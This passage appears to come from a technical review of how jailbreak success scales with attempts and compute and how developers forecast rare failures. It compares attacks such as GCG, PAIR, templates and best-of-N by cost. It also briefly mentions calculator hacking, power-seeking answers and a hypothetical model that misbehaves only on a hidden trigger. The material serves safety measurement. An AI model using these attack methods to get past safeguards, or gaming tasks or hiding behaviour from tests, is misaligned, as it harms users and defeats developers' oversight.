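The formula follows from an assumption about the safest requests. Each request, or any other hidden circumstance that affects the outcome, has some probability of leading to a safe response. Halder and colleagues assume that the highest such probability is e^(−μ), and that the share of requests within a small distance of this limit follows a power law in that distance. If the limit is 1, some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero, and the formula reduces to an ordinary power law. If the limit is below 1, every request has at least some minimum chance of producing an unsafe response on each attempt.

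If that minimum is 1%, the exponential factor is about 0.90 after ten attempts, 0.37 after a hundred and 0.00004 after a thousand. Its effect would be hard to see in a test that stopped at ten attempts, and a power law fitted to the results would badly underestimate the attacker's success after a thousand.

This result is mathematically consistent with the work of Schaeffer and colleagues, who had already worked out a case of this kind. For a distribution in which p never falls below some value a, they found failures proportional to (1 − a)^N/N, which is the formula above with ν = 1. Halder and colleagues add the claim that strong attacks push real models into this regime.

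Halder and colleagues' evidence includes a comparison of two models under attack. On the logarithmic plot, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bends well away from a straight line, while the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stays close to one. They conclude that the form of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many ways besides safety training, and a curve can look straight because the test ended before the exponential factor became visible.

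They also built a toy model to show how the change could happen. It uses ideas from the theory of spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions and can settle into many arrangements. In the model, a response is a string of binary choices, and the prompt determines which strings are likely. Likely strings form clusters, some of which the researchers label unsafe. An injected prompt shifts probability towards the unsafe clusters. A weak shift leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, which produces a power law. A strong shift gives every prompt at least some minimum probability of an unsafe response, which produces the exponential term. The toy model shows that one mechanism can produce both laws, though real language models need not work this way.

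### An exponent that keeps rising

*Escaping Alignment* starts from a different picture, in which a harmful response has to get over a barrier. Part of the barrier, α, belongs to the request and stays fixed. Another part, η, varies at random with each alteration of the prompt and matters less at higher temperatures, T. The chance of a harmful response to one altered prompt is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

In the model, α follows a normal distribution across requests, and η follows an exponential distribution across alterations, with a typical size that also varies between requests. Averaging over the alterations gives each request its own per-attempt success probability. Across requests, these probabilities are approximately log-normal, meaning that their logarithms approximately follow a normal distribution.

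As p approaches zero, a log-normal density eventually falls faster than any power of p, so extremely hard requests are scarcer than a power law requires. The exponent is therefore not fixed. Its local value, the steepness of the curve on logarithmic axes showing the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, keeps rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N. When difficulty varies widely between requests, this rise is slow, so the curve can pass for a power law over a modest range of attempts.

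The main experiments used 400 requests from AdvBench, another public test set, and two open models, Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. Each attempt added random noise to the numbers that represent the words of the request inside the model, which requires white-box access. A smaller test with character changes like those of Hughes and colleagues supported the same distributions. The largest runs made 10,000 attempts on each request and continued after successes, which allows much better estimates of p than stopping at the first success.

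On the 3B model, the local exponent climbed from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off. This does not rule out a fixed exponent, because the values at both ends of that range are doubtful. Almost any distribution gives a low exponent at first, because the unbroken share starts near 1 and cannot fall quickly. With a Beta distribution, the local exponent also climbs for a while before it settles.

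The upper end depends heavily on the judge, a small model called Granite Guardian. In a blind check of 500 responses, a human reader agreed with about 14% of its flags. On the 20 hardest requests, the reader found harm in 2 of the 97 responses that Granite had flagged but a stricter judge had not. The measured probability of success on those requests was therefore mostly Granite's false-alarm rate. False alarms keep p from falling below a minimum, which makes the unbroken share fall faster and raises the local exponent.

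Results for the 7B model are more convincing. Up to 5,000 attempts, no single request accounted for more than half of the unbroken share, so the trend did not depend on one unusual case. Between 30 and 3,000 attempts, the local exponent rose from 0.33 to 0.89 with Granite as judge. With the stricter HarmBench judge, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65, and a log-normal model fitted to that judge's labels predicted a rise from 0.13 to 0.63. The human reader accepted about 79% of the HarmBench judge's flags on the 3B model.

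The log-normal model also predicted results beyond its fitting data better than the Beta model did. Both were fitted to the first 100 attempts, with repeated responses to each altered prompt, and then used to forecast the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts. With Granite's labels, the log-normal forecast was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on both Qwen models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta forecast. The log-normal forecast also had the smaller error under the stricter labels. This is good evidence that the exponent drifts for this attack on these models. But the experiments covered only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so they don't show that a log-normal holds for the systems that Hughes and colleagues attacked.

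Some evidence supports the barrier picture. Hughes and colleagues found that models could not describe any difference between prompts that worked and prompts that failed. But *Escaping Alignment* reports that a simple linear formula, applied to the 3B model's internal activity after it had read an altered prompt, predicted much of the variation in that prompt's chance of success. In one test, adjusting the noise slightly along the direction the formula identified raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and adjusting it the opposite way lowered the rate to 2.2%. Random adjustments of the same size had almost no effect. These results help explain why some alterations work better than others. The shape of the curve in N, however, depends on how difficulty varies between requests, and the case for a log-normal distribution of difficulty rests on the fit to the data.

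If requests have the same typical difficulty on two models, attackers will break more of them in the first few attempts on the model with the wider spread of difficulty, but fewer in total at very large budgets. *Escaping Alignment* presents this as a reason for developers to favour a wide spread, but it would be a good trade only if the requests that stay unbroken are the dangerous ones.

### A short list of requests can imitate a new law

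*Escaping Alignment* suggests that the exponential term Halder and colleagues reported may come from the size of the test set. For a list of P requests, the expected unbroken share after N attempts on each is an average of P exponentials, one per request. Once nearly all the other requests have broken, this share is about (1 − p_min)^N/P, where p_min is the chance that a single attempt breaks the hardest request. The unbroken share of any finite list eventually falls exponentially like this if all its requests can be broken.

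On the 3B model with Granite's labels, the hardest request had a p of about 0.9%, and the exponential decline began after roughly a hundred attempts. The paper then repeated the calculation on random subsets of the requests. Larger subsets followed the log-normal curve for more attempts before departing from it. This is expected with a finite list, because a larger sample is more likely to contain very hard requests.

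The result shows that a short list can create an exponential term, but it doesn't refute Halder and colleagues. They used optimised prompts, whereas *Escaping Alignment* used random noise and excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step. An optimised prompt might well give every request a substantial chance of succeeding. The exponential term could also come from false alarms, since Halder and colleagues used a language model, Mistral 7B, as the judge. No exponential term appeared with the same judge when no text was injected, but the judge's error rate could be higher on the unusual responses that injected text tends to produce.

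### Requests that never break

The opposite departure from a power law occurs if some requests have p = 0, so that no number of attempts will break them. If these requests make up a share c of the test set, the unbroken share cannot fall below c, and ASR@N levels off at 1 − c.

Suppose 10% of requests are unbreakable and the share of the others still unbroken after N attempts is N^(−0.3). Overall, 33% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, 16% after 10,000, and 11% after a million. The early part of the curve could be mistaken for a power law with a somewhat smaller exponent, and an attacker who extrapolated from it would overestimate how many requests further attempts would break.

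A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible text a nonzero probability. A probability of exactly zero is more likely to come from something outside the model, such as a filter that blocks every version of a request the attack can generate. It can also come from the choice of attack, for example when the searcher never tries an imitator's trigger.

Experiments can't distinguish a per-attempt success probability p of zero from a very small one. In the 10,000-attempt runs, 39 of the 400 requests on the 3B model and 43 on the 7B model never produced a response that both judges flagged. A request with p of one in ten thousand would remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts 37% of the time, so some of these requests may be breakable. Of 200 HarmBench requests, 86 remained unbroken after 1,950 attempts under the stricter judge, and 135 when both judges had to agree. The power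 law, Beta and log-normal forecasts all came within about 10% of the measured unbroken share on these labels, so the results do little to show which forecast is better.

### Data that would decide between the accounts

The accounts disagree most clearly about the local exponent at large numbers of attempts.

| Requests with the smallest p | Unbroken share after many attempts | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
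| Density like p^(b−1) (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Falls as N^(−b) | Settles at b |
| Log-normal (*Escaping Alignment*) | Falls faster than any fixed power | Rises roughly with log N |
| Minimum p above zero (Halder and colleagues) | Falls as N^(−ν) × e^(−μN) | Rises in proportion to N |
| A share c with p = 0 | Levels off at c | Falls to zero |

Measuring this takes many requests as well as many attempts. After 10,000 attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 35 of the 159 requests had still not succeeded. That is enough to estimate the share of requests that remain unbroken, but few for estimating how fast that share falls. Once the share reaches 1%, a list of 159 has only one or two unbroken requests left, and the curve depends more on those particular requests than on the model. A list of several thousand would still have dozens at that point.

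Lengthening the list of requests would also test whether an exponential term is real. If a strong attack gives every request some minimum chance of breaking, the exponential decline should begin at about the same number of attempts however long the list is. If the decline appears only because the list is too short, it should begin later as the list grows. The delay can be very large under a power law, because the smallest p in a list of P requests shrinks as P^(−1/b). At b = 0.3, a list ten times as long would postpone the exponential decline by a factor of about 2,000. The added requests would have to come from the same source as the originals, since a harder batch would shift the curve by itself.

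The attack should continue after the first success, so that each request's p is estimated from more than one success. People should also read the flagged responses for the last requests to break, because those requests determine the end of the curve. In the one case where *Escaping Alignment* checked such responses by hand, most of the apparent successes were false alarms.

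## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries, and the public may then send it billions. Some failures will appear only after release, so the developer has to extrapolate from the tests to predict them. One kind of forecast keeps the list of requests fixed and predicts how many will succeed when an attacker tries each one more times. The other predicts what will happen when the model receives many more distinct queries, perhaps answering each only once.

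### More attempts at the same requests

If the share of unbroken requests follows a power law, a forecast needs only two numbers: the share still unbroken at the end of the test, and the exponent. Feng and colleagues call their forecasting method SABER, and its main formula is

1 − ASR@N = (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Here n is the number of attempts per request in the test, N is the larger number in the forecast, and α is the exponent, written b above. Suppose an attack breaks 60% of requests within 100 attempts each and α is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 0.1^0.3, or about 0.5. That share falls from 40% to 20% at 1,000 attempts and to 10% at 10,000, so the forecast success rates are 80% and 90%.

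The exponent is hard to estimate because it depends on the requests for which attacks rarely or never succeeded in the test. The simplest approach uses each request's observed success rate, so it assigns a probability of zero to any request with no successes. SABER instead assumes that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, which can produce a power law, and fits that distribution by maximizing the likelihood of the observed numbers of successes. A request with no successes is then evidence that some probabilities are small rather than zero.

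Feng and colleagues tested SABER with three attacks, two target models and two judges, for a total of 12 configurations. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, then used SABER to forecast the success rate after 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts per request. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simplest approach. For random character changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.6% under one of the judges. SABER predicted 89.4%, and the simplest approach predicted 77.2%.

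These forecasts extended only ten times beyond the test, and in half of the configurations the true rate was above 97%, which leaves little room for a large error in percentage points. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, SABER predicted 96.4% and the true rate was 98.7%. The error was only 2.3 points, but the predicted share of unbroken requests (3.6%) was nearly three times the true share (1.3%). The remaining errors tended to be underestimates of the attacker's success, which are more dangerous than overestimates.

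The Beta assumption passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 configurations. The largest forecast error, about six points, came from one of the other three. However, passing the test is weak evidence that a Beta fits the few hardest requests. In *Escaping Alignment*, a log-normal gave better long-range forecasts than a Beta.

The fitted exponents help explain why random character changes overtook ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini by the fifteenth attempt. Under the same judge, α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for random character changes. Halving the share of unbroken requests therefore takes about 76 times as many attempts with ADV-LLM, but only six or seven times as many with character changes. After 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM had broken 75% of requests, compared with 93% for character changes.

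Such a test should usually include more requests rather than more attempts at each. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. The estimate applies only to the attack, target, judge and list of requests used in the test, so changing any of them requires a new estimate.

### More queries than the test contained

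Most of the queries that a deployed model receives were not in any test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how dangerous the worst of these new queries will be. They use each query's elicitation probability, because a query that produced only harmless responses in the test may still have come close to producing a harmful one. Their method has five steps:

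1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the deployment queries, and measure the elicitation probability p of each. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, a single run of the model is enough, because the probabilities it assigns to the successive words multiply to give p. For a broader behaviour, sample many responses and count.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 when p is one in a hundred and 0.4 when p is one half.
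3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. About one query in m should score as high as the top one, two in m as high as the next, and so on.
4. Plot the logarithm of these shares against the scores, and fit a straight line to the ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of one in n, where n is the number of deployment queries, and convert the score there back into a probability.

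A straight line on this plot means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time queries become ten times rarer. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the line gives p = 10^(−6) for the top one in a hundred and 10^(−4) for the top one in a thousand. In base 10, −log p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it will be about 2.7 for the top query in ten thousand and 1.8 for the top query in a hundred thousand, so p will be about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer whose worst test query failed once in ten thousand responses should then expect one query in a deployment of 100,000 to fail about once in 60 responses.

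Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The largest values from many distributions tend toward one of three forms, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line here. Jones and colleagues support the choice of the Gumbel with a loose analogy to the way a model's errors shrink during training, so the case for the method depends mainly on how well it forecasts.

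The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for information about 19 topics in dangerous chemistry and biology, with 100,000 machine-written queries on each. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. The tests used 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments used 10,000 to 90,000. To estimate the chance that at least one response in a deployment shows the behaviour, the researchers simulated up to 500,000 queries.

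The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of the true probabilities were tiny, because the behaviour was usually one exact sentence, and a large relative error in a tiny probability may not matter much.

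Forecasts were more accurate for behaviours closer to what developers care about. When the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information, the average error was a factor of about 1.5, although these simulated deployments had at most 10,000 queries. In another experiment, they varied the standing instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was about five percentage points, but it rose to 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when developers most need a forecast.

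### Probabilities too small to sample

Jones and colleagues relied on exact sentences largely because sampling takes a lot of computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the computation with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more likely and sample from this unsafe copy. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, a harmful response that the copy is a thousand times more likely to write counts as a thousandth of a failure.

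On five open models, this method gave estimates close to those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in ten thousand. The method needs white-box access.

The same idea works when the inputs vary instead of the responses. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how often a random input leads a model to choose a particular token (a word or part of one), when the model always chooses the most likely next token. The probabilities ranged from one in a hundred thousand to one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to find anything. To learn the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about four billion random inputs, which was feasible because the models had at most four layers.

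Importance sampling was the most accurate method. It uses gradients to find inputs that favour the token, so it is a form of red teaming with a correction at the end, and it tends to return zero when the search finds nothing. Activation extrapolation, the alternative, needs no failing input. One version records the model's internal state on each input, splits each state into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into about four billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than random sampling.

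Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because estimating the probability of an output can be easier than finding an input that produces it. They illustrate this with a program that scrambles its input into a code using the SHA-256 hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

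Later work extends both approaches. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) search among a small model's internal states in stages, keeping those closest to producing the token and generating new ones near them. This makes estimates of zero less common. Their method was often more accurate than the pairing method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, pairing could score better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that errs in that direction.

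*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to tests that models almost always pass. It measures failure rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate, and finds that failure rates can differ by a factor of 2.4 between models with more than 99.9% accuracy.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only black-box access. Eshra and colleagues tested it on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, looking for extremely long responses. The method turns random numbers into prompts, keeps the prompts that draw the longest responses, varies those, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of four stages, the final event has a probability of one in ten thousand. The method can work with as few as 200 responses. But the probability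 applies to prompts generated in this artificial way, and generating them differently gives a different result. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of how often the behaviour will occur in deployment.

### How well the assumptions hold

Forecasts of rare failures from a small test assume that deployment queries will resemble the test queries, that nobody adapts later queries to earlier responses, and that the trend in the tail of the test results continues to rarer failures. Jones and colleagues could not test the first assumption because they drew both the test and deployment queries from a single pool.

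OpenAI has forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next response, and counted various kinds of misbehaviour. The rates they predicted were generally within a factor of two to five of those measured after release. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which they predicted would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The true rate was 35.2.

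Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how tools behaved. Changes in what users asked would alone have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5. This is good evidence that last month's ordinary queries are a fair guide to next month's, but only for behaviours common enough to count. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers set the limit of detection at about three cases in 100,000, and a forecast about one query in a billion depends on cases far rarer than that.

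Attackers are less likely to keep sending the same sort of query. Jones and colleagues modelled attackers who write all their queries in advance, and SABER assumes that attempts are independent. Angell and colleagues show how much an attacker could gain by choosing the wording. They had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request to the open model Phi-4, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker who builds on the wordings that come closest to working is no longer drawing queries from the population that the developer tested.

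Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to accurately forecast the worst query in a larger set. But they split the rewordings at random, so the test would have included another wording of nearly every request in the larger set. This is easier than forecasting the response to a request that nobody thought to test.

The tail can also depart from the line when the test and deployment prompts come from the same pool. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among about 2,000 others, and were too low by a factor of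 about 60.

They trace such errors to three causes. Random variation in the test scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. If the test is missing a rare kind of input, the forecast is too low, and fitting a better line to the same ten points can't correct it.

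Schwarzer and Niekum propose making forecasts more accurate by changing the model rather than the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large mock deployment, and train the model so that its results on the test predict its results in the mock deployment. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60. The training can only help if the large set of inputs includes the rare kind.

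### A condition missing from the test

Suppose a model misbehaves 90% of the time when a query contains a certain trigger, and that one query in ten million contains it. A test of 1,000 queries has about one chance in ten thousand of including the trigger. If it does not, the results are the same as for an otherwise identical model with no trigger, so any forecast calculated from them is the same for both models. In a deployment of a billion queries, about a hundred will contain the trigger, and the model will misbehave on about 90 of them.

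Sampling more responses to each test query would not help, since it only measures the harmless queries more precisely. A better theory of tails would not help either, because the scores of ordinary queries contain no information about the trigger. SABER has the same limitation when none of the attack's variations contains the trigger. A trigger found in one query in ten million is also about 300 times rarer than the smallest rate that Williams and colleagues set out to detect.

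The condition missing from tests of an imitator may be deployment itself, which Wu and Hilton suppose the model could recognise from clues. Testing on real conversations removes some of these clues. Williams and colleagues found that their model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in simulated deployment as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. Using real conversations makes a test harder to recognise, but it does not add a rare trigger to the test.

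Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the chance of a catastrophic response on an artificial population of inputs, broad enough that every possible deployment input has some probability. Catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident. The population would include any phrase that triggers a catastrophe, but a trigger of ten particular words could be far rarer than the one-in-a-billion events in their experiments. Importance sampling would still have to find the trigger. Activation extrapolation might not have to, if the model's internal states on ordinary inputs contain enough information to predict its response to the trigger. So far, the evidence for this comes from single tokens in models with at most four layers.

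## Experiments that price attacks in computing power

Two attacks that make the same number of attempts can use very different amounts of computing power. Beyer and colleagues compared the computing power needed for one optimisation step in each of five attacks with that needed to sample one more response of 256 tokens. A step of PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the prompt after each failure, took 35 times as much as sampling a response. A step of GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses the target's gradients to improve a suffix, took 92 times as much, and a step of a GCG variant that also uses a judge's scores took 392 times as much.

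### Counting the operations

For each token it processes, a language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A model with N parameters that reads or writes L tokens therefore uses about

FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × L

At this rate, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations (4 TFLOPs) to write a response of 250 tokens. Computing gradients also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

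Ehghaghi and colleagues used this formula to price three attacks. Each attempt includes the following work:

- Templates: the target writes a response and the judge reads it. The attack picks one of eight ready-made disguises for the request at random, which costs almost nothing.
- PAIR: the target and judge do the same work, and the attacker model also rewrites the prompt.
- GCG: the target and judge do the same work, and the target also makes the equivalent of 131 forward passes over the prompt. Of these, 128 test candidate suffixes and three cover the gradients.

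For an 8-billion-parameter target and a 100-token prompt, the 131 passes take about 210 TFLOPs, roughly 50 times as much computation as writing the response.

The judge can use more computing power than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a judge with 8 billion parameters and put its average input at 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, which would take about 32 TFLOPs per response. That token count can't be right, because they also report that templates succeeded on half the requests to their smallest model using about 8 TFLOPs per request, including the judge. Their totals fit an input of about 500 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters. Even then, the judge uses twice as much computing power as an 8-billion-parameter target and about 30 times as much as a half-billion-parameter target. An attacker can avoid running the judge by reading the responses, but a developer searching through millions of responses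 can't read them all.

### The compute needed to break half the requests

Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed each attack up to ten attempts at each of 200 HarmBench requests and stopped at the first success. For each limit on attempts, they plotted the attack's success rate across the requests against the average FLOPs used per request, which they call a risk-compute curve. The table gives the average compute, in TFLOPs per request, at which each attack had succeeded on half the requests.

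| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |

On the final version of Tulu 3, an open model, GCG used nearly 20 times as much computing power as templates but broke fewer requests. After ten attempts, it had broken 54% of them, compared with 79% for PAIR and 90% for templates. The figures in the table include computing power used on requests that never broke, so GCG used about 1,000 TFLOPs for each request it broke.

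These attacks still take too little computing power to deter a serious attacker. A GCG run over all 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics card, or one to three minutes per request.

GCG needed 20 times as much computing power against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, while templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against GCG and poorly against templates. But most of the difference arises because larger models take more computing power to run. By their formula, a GCG step takes about ten times as much computing power on the 7B model as on the 0.5B model, so the attack needed only about twice as many steps. Templates also needed about twice as many attempts, but each attempt took only about one and a half times as much computing power, because the judge stayed the same size. The success rates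 after ten attempts are better evidence of real resistance. They fell from 99% to 73% for GCG and from 99% to 94% for templates.

Tulu 3 was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers halved the computation needed for a template attack, from 52 to 26 TFLOPs. Safety training on Qwen3 4B raised the computation needed for PAIR from 31 to 45 TFLOPs, but made the model more vulnerable to GCG. GCG broke half the requests on the safety-trained version with 189 TFLOPs, but did not reach half on the ordinary version within ten attempts. The researchers attribute this to the safety training's use of attacks in natural language, which GCG's suffixes do not resemble. Averages also hid large differences between topics. On the safety-trained model, template attacks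 on harassment requests needed about five times as much computation as those on cybercrime requests.

An attacker can save computation by searching on a small model and using the results against a larger one. Suffixes optimised on Qwen2.5 0.5B succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests against Qwen3 8B, but on only 6% of those in another test set, JailbreakBench. The success rate rose over the first few optimisation steps on the small model and then levelled off.

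The limit of ten attempts puts GCG at a disadvantage, since Beyer and colleagues ran it for 250 steps. In one example from Ehghaghi and colleagues, the suffix began as a row of exclamation marks, and many of them remained after ten steps. When GCG succeeds after one or two steps, the optimisation has probably contributed little, even though the attacker spent computing power on it.

The computing power reported for PAIR is probably too low, because the judge received the rewritten prompt instead of the original request. In another printed example, the original request was for help with pirating files undetected. By the tenth attempt, the attacker model had turned this into a request for a guide to sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. All the targets were open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures are little evidence of how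 much computing power it would take to attack much larger commercial systems.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

When Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B, an optimised suffix reached 84% success after 50 attempts, compared with 46% for plain repetition. But finding the suffix took 250 steps of GCG, each using as much computation as sampling 92 responses, or about 23,000 responses in total. Plain repetition reached 65% after 1,000 responses, and would reach about 78% after 23,000 if its failures kept falling at the same rate. This extrapolates a long way from two points, but it suggests that most of the suffix's advantage at 50 attempts would disappear if both methods used the same amount of computation.

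An attacker may succeed more often with the same amount of computation by running a short search and then sampling many responses. The same search, stopped after five steps and followed by 50 responses, succeeded on 64% of requests and used about as much computation as generating 510 responses. Across their experiments, Beyer and colleagues found that moving computation from optimisation to sampling could match the original attack's success with up to 100 times less computation. Matching it with the least computation usually took 100 to 200 responses from the finished prompt, whereas the original attacks sampled one.

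*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compares four families of attack by the computation they use, measured in FLOPs: optimisation of the prompt's tokens, self-refinement by an attacker model, selection from many samples, and genetic algorithms. Attacks that rewrite prompts in ordinary language tended to be the most successful for a given amount of computation. To find out why, the researchers started a rewriting attack and an optimisation attack from the same state, and the rewriting attack made more progress. Rewritten prompts were also both highly successful and highly stealthy. The computation needed also depended on the request, and misinformation was generally easier to obtain than other harmful content.

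Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) had earlier reached the opposite result in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, which also counted total FLOPs, on ten open models. The best attack used random search to optimise a suffix and succeeded on 89% of requests on average, compared with 28% for GCG and 13% for PAIR. After the researchers adapted the attacks to a filter that rejected prompts containing very rare word combinations, the success rates were still 82%, 24% and 13%.

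The two results conflict less than they appear to. The random search combined optimisation with a good prompt, because it placed its suffix inside a template that people had written, and the FLOP count excluded their work. Boreiko and colleagues also gave every target standing instructions to behave safely, which may have weakened PAIR more than the random search. Random search and GCG both optimise a suffix, yet they differ by 61 percentage points, so a ranking of whole families of attacks is fragile.

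### Counting calls to the target

Outsiders can't calculate the FLOPs a closed model uses, because they don't know its size. They can count their calls to it, which may be scarcer than computation because providers limit usage and suspend accounts that send suspicious requests. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target model and counted calls to the attacker model separately.

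The ranking of attacks changed with the number of calls allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses an attacker model to grow and prune a tree of prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of HarmBench requests within five calls to the target, compared with 43.5% for best-of-N sampling. Within 100 calls, best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. A handwritten template that disguises requests as code succeeded on 62% on the first call, without an attacker model.

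Even at a fixed success rate, which of two attacks is more efficient can depend on whether calls to the target or calls to the attacker model are counted. To succeed on 60% of JailbreakBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B, an attack called ReNeLLM needed only one call to the target per request, while PAIR needed a limit of 13. But ReNeLLM made an average of 17.5 calls to its attacker model, compared with 7.1 for PAIR, because ReNeLLM rewrites each prompt until a filter accepts it.

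Which attack uses less computation depends on the relative size of the attacker and target models. PAIR stops when it succeeds, so it probably averaged seven or eight calls to the target rather than 13. If every call takes the same computation, PAIR uses slightly less, with about 15 calls in total against 18 or 19 for ReNeLLM. If a call to the target takes more than about one and a half times as much computation as a call to the attacker model, ReNeLLM uses less. The attacker model in He and colleagues' experiments had 7 billion parameters, and a leading commercial target would take many times more computation per call. This comparison leaves out the computation used by ReNeLLM's filter. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a benchmark that measures tokens per query, lists ReNeLLM among the attacks that use few tokens and PAIR among those that use many.

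He and colleagues also built an attack that rewrites each request once, changes some characters and presents the result as code. With at most 20 calls to the target per request, it succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5, 80% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Best-of-N sampling succeeded on 7%, 2% and 12%, respectively. Best-of-N used no attacker model, but each of its calls was much less effective on these targets.

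### Saturating curves and power laws

Wang and colleagues describe the relation between computation and success with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Such a curve has the general form

S(C) = S_max × (1 − e^(−C/C₀))

Here C is the computation used, S_max is the success rate at which the curve levels off, and C₀ sets how quickly the curve approaches that rate. An attack reaches 63% of S_max when C = C₀ and 95% when C = 3C₀. An attack with a small C₀ and a low S_max can therefore be the best choice when little computation is available but the worst when there is plenty.

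This seems to conflict with the power law that Hughes and colleagues found, but a single request already produces a saturating exponential. If each attempt costs k FLOPs and succeeds with probability p, a budget of C buys C/k attempts. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − p)^(C/k) ≈ 1 − e^(−pC/k)

which has a ceiling of 1 and C₀ equal to k/p. An attack that gives every request about the same p produces this curve for the whole test set, whereas a wide spread of p can produce a power law. Two attacks on the same model and the same requests can therefore follow different laws.

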